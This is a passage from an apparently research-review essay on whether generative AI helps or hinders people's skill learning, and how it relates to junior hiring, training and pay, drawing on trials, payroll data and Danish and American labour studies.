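The condition means that people who make no effort learn nothing, however much AI they use. Yao assumes that people who do make an effort learn more from each hour of practice when they use more AI. For example, if the skill built is z = e × (1 + a), where e is hours of effort and a is AI use, ten hours of effort build 10 units of skill without AI and 15 with a = 0.5. Yao calls this the complement mode. In the substitute mode, a person hands every puzzle to AI and builds no skill, though both people would have a good record of solved puzzles.

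Codeforces doesn't record who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more puzzles at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among people who never appeared in the supervised finals, those whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. Among those who did appear, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. ICPC finalists who had started competing after GitHub Copilot's release tended to have higher team scores if they had shifted further towards this style of practice (p = 0.055).

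This is consistent with the idea that AI helps people who keep making an effort, but there are other explanations. People who are improving for any reason also solve more puzzles on the first attempt, which could explain the finalists' result. If AI had caused the shift in practice habits, one would expect a sharp change when Copilot or ChatGPT came out, but there was none. The effect in the open pool is also small. The study's main contribution is showing that the same habits can accompany slower progress in one group and better results in another, so a record of AI use is weak evidence by itself of whether someone is learning.

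### When people learned more with AI

Several studies found the opposite of Shen and Tamkin. Support workers in the earliest large workplace study kept their gains when the assistant went down. In the study by Cruces and colleagues, less educated participants did slightly better on follow-up questions if they had used AI.

The most careful contrary result comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on their topic. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-4o, which was already open on their screens, and supervisors watched both groups. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been given access scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%.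 A week later, again without AI, they were still 5.1 points ahead, about 76% of the original gain.

Only 68% of the students with access used AI, so if the whole effect came through the users, they gained about 0.4 SD. Some students broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain. Students with better grades and admission test scores tended to gain more, as in the patent trial, where the people who already knew most were the ones who learned.

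In law, a trial with about 100 students at the University of Minnesota also points towards learning. According to Midwest Frontier AI, it compared students who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start with students who used it only for final editing. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a podcast with one of the researchers, reports that the students who started with AI did better later, even after they lost access to it. The later work seems to have built on the same legal materials, so these students may have kept a better grasp of one problem rather than gained a lasting skill.

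AI can also coach people instead of giving them answers. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Yao cites an older example from chess, a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer took the place of an opponent, so the player still had to find the moves.

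### Does effort explain the difference?

Across these studies, people usually learned when they kept doing the thinking themselves and usually didn't when they handed it over to AI. Contractor and Reyes sorted AI users by their conversations. About half had used AI mainly to explain things, and their gains on the knowledge test lasted the week. About a third had used it to write for them, and the improvement in their essays disappeared when they had to write alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran trials with 1,222 people in total and found that those who'd had AI later did about 0.42 SD worse on unaided work than those who hadn't. Fan notes that the harm was mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In Argentina, people who worked longer with the assistant understood the problem much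 better than those who finished quickly.

In each of these comparisons, though, people chose how hard to think, and the more motivated ones might have learned more anyway. Fan counts three experiments that randomly varied the kind of help the AI gave and none that randomly varied effort, and concludes that the effort explanation is plausible but not established. Bastani and colleagues came closest to varying effort, by giving some students a version of the chatbot that offered hints and withheld solutions. Those students' practice marks rose by 127%, and their exam marks were not detectably lower than those of students without AI. The hints probably worked by making students think, but the trial did not measure that.

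Whether users learn also seems to depend on which work they still do, not just on how much effort they make. Contractor and Reyes found that AI did not change how long students worked, but those with access spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. AI took over some of the typing, and the students used the time on the part that taught them the subject. For Shen and Tamkin's engineers, writing and debugging the code was the part that taught them the library, so when they delegated it they learned less about it. More struggle isn't always better either. Fan describes a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which students who got only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than students whom the AI told what to fix, perhaps because beginners don't always know how to act on a question.

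That could explain the patent lawyers' results better than effort alone. A senior can see why an AI's suggested claim is too narrow, and learns from judging it. A junior who works just as hard may not see the problem. But this is a guess, since the reports of the trial don't compare how hard seniors and juniors worked with the tool. A fair test would randomly assign juniors and seniors to receive answers, hints or criticism from the AI, then examine all of them without it.

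Experienced people can lose skill as well. After clinics introduced an AI system that helps doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to a study by Budzyń and colleagues that Yao cites. The study compared rates before and after the change and wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have changed in the same period. It also studied an image-reading system, not an LLM. Still, that system searches for growths on the doctor's behalf, while InFlow's suggestions left the lawyer to judge the words. Seniority may protect a skill only as long as the senior person keeps using it.

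Even people who know that effort would benefit them may not make it. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a junior researcher choosing between a quick project with an immediate reward and a longer one with a larger reward later. AI makes success more likely for someone with little skill but prevents learning by doing. If quick rewards are tempting and self-control is difficult, access to AI can lead the researcher to choose the quick project and end up worse off. In some versions of the model, AI leads people to build more skill, so the theory doesn't settle the question either.

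### Training people on tasks that AI now does

In many professions, juniors learn by doing useful work that seniors hand down, such as first drafts, routine analysis and data cleaning. AI does much of this work well. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests (Law360, *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*). So a firm that wants the best draft now has less reason to give the job to a trainee. Cline (2026) argues in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* that this disrupts the ways lawyers have always acquired competence, including drafting and legal research.

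Yao describes a similar change in surgery, citing Beane's research. Robotic surgery let the expert at the console operate with less help, so trainees had less to do and the approved ways of learning stopped working. Some trainees found unofficial ways to learn.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come largely from people who built their judgement before AI existed, so a firm that stops training juniors saves money at once but runs short of seniors perhaps fifteen years later. Because trained people can take their skills to other firms, each firm has a reason to leave training to the others. If they all do, none will have experienced people to recruit. The essay adds that firms adopting AI already seem to hire fewer juniors. Autor has argued elsewhere that high-level judgement will stay valuable even if AI devalues routine knowledge work. In reply, Issues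 in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* warns that this judgement may be lost too, because people acquire it through routine work.

One objection is that AI can teach better than the old drudgery did. Brookings accepts that this is possible in principle, but argues that the tools people use hand over answers and that students ask for solutions rather than hints. Contractor and Reyes's results weaken that argument. Among their students with access to ordinary ChatGPT, 57% used it to explain concepts, compared with 31% who used it to draft. But those students worked in a supervised room and their pay depended on what they learned, so their incentives differed from those of a trainee with a deadline.

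The argument also holds only if the professions will still need the skill that juniors fail to acquire. In the invented job described earlier, an AI that plans better than the expert makes the expert's planning skill worthless, so nothing is lost if juniors never develop it. The danger is greatest when AI does the junior's work but still needs a senior to check it. Patent law appears to be at that stage now, and if the stage lasts only a few years, the shortage of seniors may never matter. But no one can know in advance how long it will last, and training a replacement takes seven years or more.

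So far there is little sign that trainee work has disappeared in academic economics, where research assistants clean data, write code and run first estimates. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used AI to read the acknowledgements of 11,718 working papers. The share thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after it. Papers appear long after the research is done, so these figures may not yet reflect the newest tools, and whether a paper thanks an assistant depends on custom as well as hiring. In the series on statistical methods, only 2 of 28 papers in 2026 thanked an assistant and 8 disclosed AI use, but Wallsten singled out that series after looking at all of them.

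Firms that want to keep training people could start by measuring unaided skill separately from output. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, suggests having employees explain the reasoning behind a draft or review a prepared example before they consult the assistant. Yao's results suggest letting trainees practise with AI and then examining them without it. Whether such exams would help depends on why the finalists did well. If the prospect of a supervised contest made them practise properly, an exam at the end of training would do the same for trainees. If the contest only picked out people who would have practised properly anyway, a firm could use an exam to see which juniors had learned the job, but the others would still need someone to teach them.

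## What do hiring and pay show?

Juniors can learn on the job only if firms hire them. Trials fix both the tasks and the workers, so they can't show whether firms do. Juniors and seniors in the same profession usually do different tasks, as Lichtinger points out. At a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos, while a partner manages clients and decides strategy. If a trial asks both to write a memo, the associate may gain more from AI, as less skilled people often do in trials. But memos are most of the associate's job and little of the partner's, and the trial can't show whether the firm would stop giving memos to associates or leave a post empty.

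Suppose a senior lawyer and two juniors complete 12 contracts a week. The juniors draft them, and the senior corrects the drafts and negotiates. The firm then buys an AI that drafts well enough for the senior to handle all 12 alone. The senior now does the work of three people, which is amplification as Comeau and Willison describe it, but the juniors have lost their jobs to the same AI, which is substitution. If researchers had asked all three to draft a contract with AI, they might have reported levelling.

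Whether the juniors keep their jobs also depends on demand. If cheaper contracts bring in three times as many clients, the firm needs three people again, but all three now have to negotiate. The juniors can stay only if they can do that part of the senior's work, perhaps with AI's help.

The three views predict different things about hiring and pay.

| | Hiring | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Firms compete for experienced people in jobs that use AI | Experienced people's pay rises faster than newcomers' |
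| Levelling | Firms give newcomers work that used to need experience | The gap between newcomers and experienced people narrows |
| Substitution | Firms hire fewer people, whatever their experience | Pay falls, or rises more slowly, at every level |

Firms also hire fewer juniors in a slump, so a fall in junior hiring alone is weak evidence about AI.

### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, revised May 2026) models the choice the law firm faced. In the model, AI takes over some of the juniors' tasks, speeds up the rest, and lets juniors take on some work that seniors used to do. If the firm needs all these tasks in fairly fixed proportions, the first two effects reduce the number of juniors it employs and the third increases it.

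To see which effects dominate, they used LinkedIn résumés from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms, and almost 200 million job advertisements, from 2015 to early 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which was under 4% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs.

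From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and kept doing so. Juniors at adopters became less likely to leave, so the fall came from slower hiring. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' job ads for juniors, but not in those for seniors. Juniors would have benefited if their job ads had begun to include tasks typical of seniors, but there is little sign of this.

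The decline in hiring began in the first quarter of 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much, so automation alone doesn't easily explain it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. They couldn't test this, and they note that the decline may prove temporary if firms expected too much. If their explanation is right, the early fall in hiring reflects what managers believed about AI rather than what it could do.

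A slump at the same firms could also explain the fall, so the researchers compared juniors with seniors inside each firm in each quarter. The gap was again about 9%. That comparison removes shocks that affect juniors and seniors equally, but not a hiring freeze, which affects juniors more because most seniors already have their jobs. The timing of the fall is more persuasive evidence. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after a firm's first integrator advertisement and was 8% lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference in the two years before. Even so, a firm that advertises for an integrator may also be reorganising in other ways.

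### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used more recent data but did not observe which firms had adopted AI. They analysed monthly records up to June 2026 from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by "exposure", a rating of how much an LLM could speed up the occupation's tasks.

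Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. As at the adopting firms Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, the difference came from slower hiring rather than more people leaving.

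Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to the model from those where they mostly work with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in delegation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds and little difference among people over 30. The same increase in collaboration was associated with about 2.4% higher employment growth at ages 41 to 49 and no clear change among the youngest. These results are the closest the employment data come to supporting the force multiplier view, because AI seems to replace beginners in some jobs and support experienced people in others. But the gain for experienced workers is small, and Claude itself classified the conversations.

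Their explanation is that AI replaces knowledge people can write down and learn from textbooks, but complements knowledge gained through practice. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. Goedecke would probably agree. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and several other things happened to young office workers in the same years.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and earlier downturns

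Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, which did relatively well early in the pandemic. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. By November 2022 the gap was back to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level, and relative employment in the most exposed fifth has since fallen by about another 17 points. A correction to pandemic hiring should have ended once that gain was gone, so it is at best a partial explanation for the fall.

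The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argue that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. Their main paper reports that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed, and that adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the estimated decline at about 18%. But their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected software firms and banks.

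Education matters more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated decline fell from 18% to about 9% and was only weakly significant. The 9% figure is better if graduates' jobs are declining for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if occupations with more graduates tend to be those that rely on textbook knowledge, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and 18% is better.

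The payroll sample may also exaggerate the decline. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers widened by 13 points in the ADP data but by only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller change could have been due to chance. Larger firms are overrepresented in the ADP sample, and new businesses may have hired some of the people that larger firms didn't.

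*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) examines whether such a decline is unusual. Meng and Chen ranked industries by today's measure of exposure to LLMs, then looked at how the same industries fared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before LLMs existed. "Young" means 22 to 24 and "older" means 35 to 44. The figures are changes in private employment in the 21 states with records for all three periods.

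| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' relative loss in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row is the gap between exposed and other industries among young workers minus the same gap among older workers. This difference is almost the same in all three periods, so a decline of this size can be explained without AI and doesn't prove that AI caused it.

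However, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both earlier periods, while recently their employment rose slightly, though that rise could be due to chance. There was also no recession this time to explain the fall. When Meng and Chen calculated the last row for three-year windows outside the 2008–09 recession, nearly all the results fell between about −8% and +9%, so −16% is unusual for ordinary times. But when they shuffled the exposure ratings among industries within the same broad sector, about 12% of the shuffles gave a result at least as extreme. Something that affected finance or information firms as a whole could therefore account for much of the fall.

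Their results from a monthly government household survey suggest that the decline began later. Young people's relative employment in exposed occupations was almost unchanged up to June 2025 and about 12% lower from July 2025 to September 2026. That timing would fit the spread of agents better than the release of ChatGPT. But the survey has few young workers in each occupation, and the drop shrank to 2% when they gave each occupation in each state equal weight. Their test was also too weak to rule out interest rates as a cause.

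### Danish workers and workplaces

An exposure rating describes what AI could do in a job, not whether anyone uses it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers about their use in a late 2024 survey of 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting, customer support and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

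Using chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used them daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users without that encouragement, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed.

Early-career employment has also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in the share of early-career workers.

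This seems to contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger, but the two teams measured different kinds of adoption. A Danish workplace counted as an adopter if it encouraged staff to use chatbots, which leaves the work with the person. An American firm counted if it was recruiting someone to build AI into its operations, which may be when a firm stops needing juniors. The Danish records also end before agents became widespread in 2025. And if firms froze hiring because of what they expected AI to do, those without chatbots could have frozen it too, so comparing them with adopters would miss the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this possibility.

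Neither the Danish nor the American study assigned AI at random. The Danish study is the better evidence on people who used chatbots up to 2024, since it has reliable pay records and data on who used them. The American study is more relevant to what happens when a firm reorganises work around AI, though it identifies adopters more crudely.

Workers can also become more productive without a pay rise. About 85% of Danish users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and employers may have kept any gain. If a skilled person's output doubled on the same salary, pay records would not show that amplification.

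### Pay for experience

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a study of American wages by Davis, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*. Pay had risen by 16.7% in computer systems design, according to the Dallas Express. Greater exposure to AI went with weaker wage growth in occupations where experienced people earn little more than beginners, but wages were rising in exposed occupations that reward experience. According to Fortune (2026), Davis reasons that automation alone should reduce both jobs and wages, so rising wages suggest that AI is helping experienced workers by taking over some of their tasks.

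The force multiplier view predicts this, but average pay also rises when firms stop hiring beginners. Suppose the senior lawyer earns $150,000 and each junior $60,000. Average pay at the firm is $90,000 with the juniors and $150,000 without them, though nobody got a raise. A study has to follow individuals to avoid this problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked individuals' base salaries and found little change. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay rose a little faster for older people newly hired into exposed jobs, a faint sign of amplification. Base salary leaves out bonuses and shares, where a gain for star performers might appear first.

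Allwork.Space's *AI Has Not Yet Hurt Overall U.S. Employment Or Wages* (2026) reports a June 2026 European Central Bank study, which found that AI's effect on total US employment and wages had been muted so far. Tech.co's *AI Boom Hasn’t Altered Labor Force or Wages* adds that jobs at high risk of substitution have declined by more than 4% since 2019, while low-risk jobs have grown by 13%. Three of those years came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause. IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025) describes research by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín that found wages fell in the industries most exposed to AI, especially for juniors. The studies use different wage data, which may explain why they disagree about pay.

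Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, asked instead what employers pay for an extra year of schooling or experience. They used about 656,000 responses to a US government survey from January 2018 to June 2026. They compared the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes software developers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers and waiters.

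Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% higher pay in exposed occupations. Afterwards the figure was about 6.9%, while it barely changed in the comparison group. The pay gain from another year of experience rose by 0.26 percentage points for someone three years into work and fell by 0.12 points for someone 25 years in. Among people with a college credential, the early-career increase was larger, at 0.43 points. Their late-career decrease was also 0.12 points but could have been due to chance.

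These are changes in the value of one more year, so they add up over a career. On the fitted curve for the whole sample, the pay gap between a beginner and someone with 18 years of experience widened by roughly 3%, and the gap at 30 years widened by less than 2%. This is modest amplification, strongest in mid-career. Even so, a graduate with 15 years of experience in an exposed occupation earned about 3% less than the comparison group's pay would predict, and beginners lost more. Some of that loss may be unrelated to AI, because it would also appear if pay for drivers and waiters had risen quickly for other reasons.

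Levy Yeyati and colleagues think that AI makes textbook knowledge easy to get and so makes judgement from practice more valuable, while some of what veterans know belongs to older ways of working. They are cautious about the claim about veterans, because the value of late-career experience may already have been changing differently in AI-exposed occupations before ChatGPT (p = 0.06). They put more weight on the rise in the value of early-career experience, but that rise was much smaller when they used the exposure ratings that Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely on. The young people who still get exposed jobs may also be unusually able, which would change the pattern of pay even if AI changed no individual's worth to an employer.

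### When AI lets more people in

Skill affects pay by making people productive and by limiting competition. Tax advisers earn a good living partly because few people can give tax advice. Lichtinger argues that AI can weaken this protection by reducing the expertise needed to enter an occupation. Existing workers then face more competition, and their pay may fall even if AI makes them better at the job.

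Suppose 100 advisers each serve 50 clients a year at $1,000 per client, so each earns $50,000. AI lets each adviser serve 60 clients, and it also lets 50 newcomers do the work to an acceptable standard. If the price falls to $700, an adviser with 60 clients earns $42,000. The adviser's output has risen by 20%, but their income has fallen by 16%. Pay is therefore a poor guide to whether AI has amplified someone's output.

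The effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that wages can rise when technology takes over the parts of a job that need less expertise, and can fall when it opens expert work to more applicants. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Freund and Mann estimate that if AI fully automated the processing and analysis of records, average pay would rise in occupations that do a lot of it, such as financial analysis, because people would have more time for their other tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger have built an index of how far AI could reduce the expertise needed in each occupation. In their model, productivity gains tend to widen wage differences and easier entry tends to narrow them. Lichtinger says it is an open question which effect will be stronger.

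Some early evidence from Denmark suggests that chatbots make it easier to enter a new occupation. Since ChatGPT's release, chatbot users have been more likely than non-users to change occupation. The clearest moves were into IT support and, to a lesser extent, office work, where people can largely choose their own tools. There was no such effect in teaching or accounting, which require years of formal education. Earnings of the users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This doesn't prove that chatbots made the moves easier, since people who have just started an unfamiliar job have more reason to use one, and people often change jobs for better pay.

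If newcomers were pushing down incumbents' pay, the drop should appear first in open occupations such as IT support and last in licensed ones such as accounting. By the end of 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard had found no significant effect on earnings in any of the 11 occupations, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. There were probably still too few newcomers to affect pay. Easier entry would lower the reward for schooling, as seen in the American survey, because a degree protects its holder less when AI supplies some of what it taught. But the reward would also fall if AI did more of the graduates' work.
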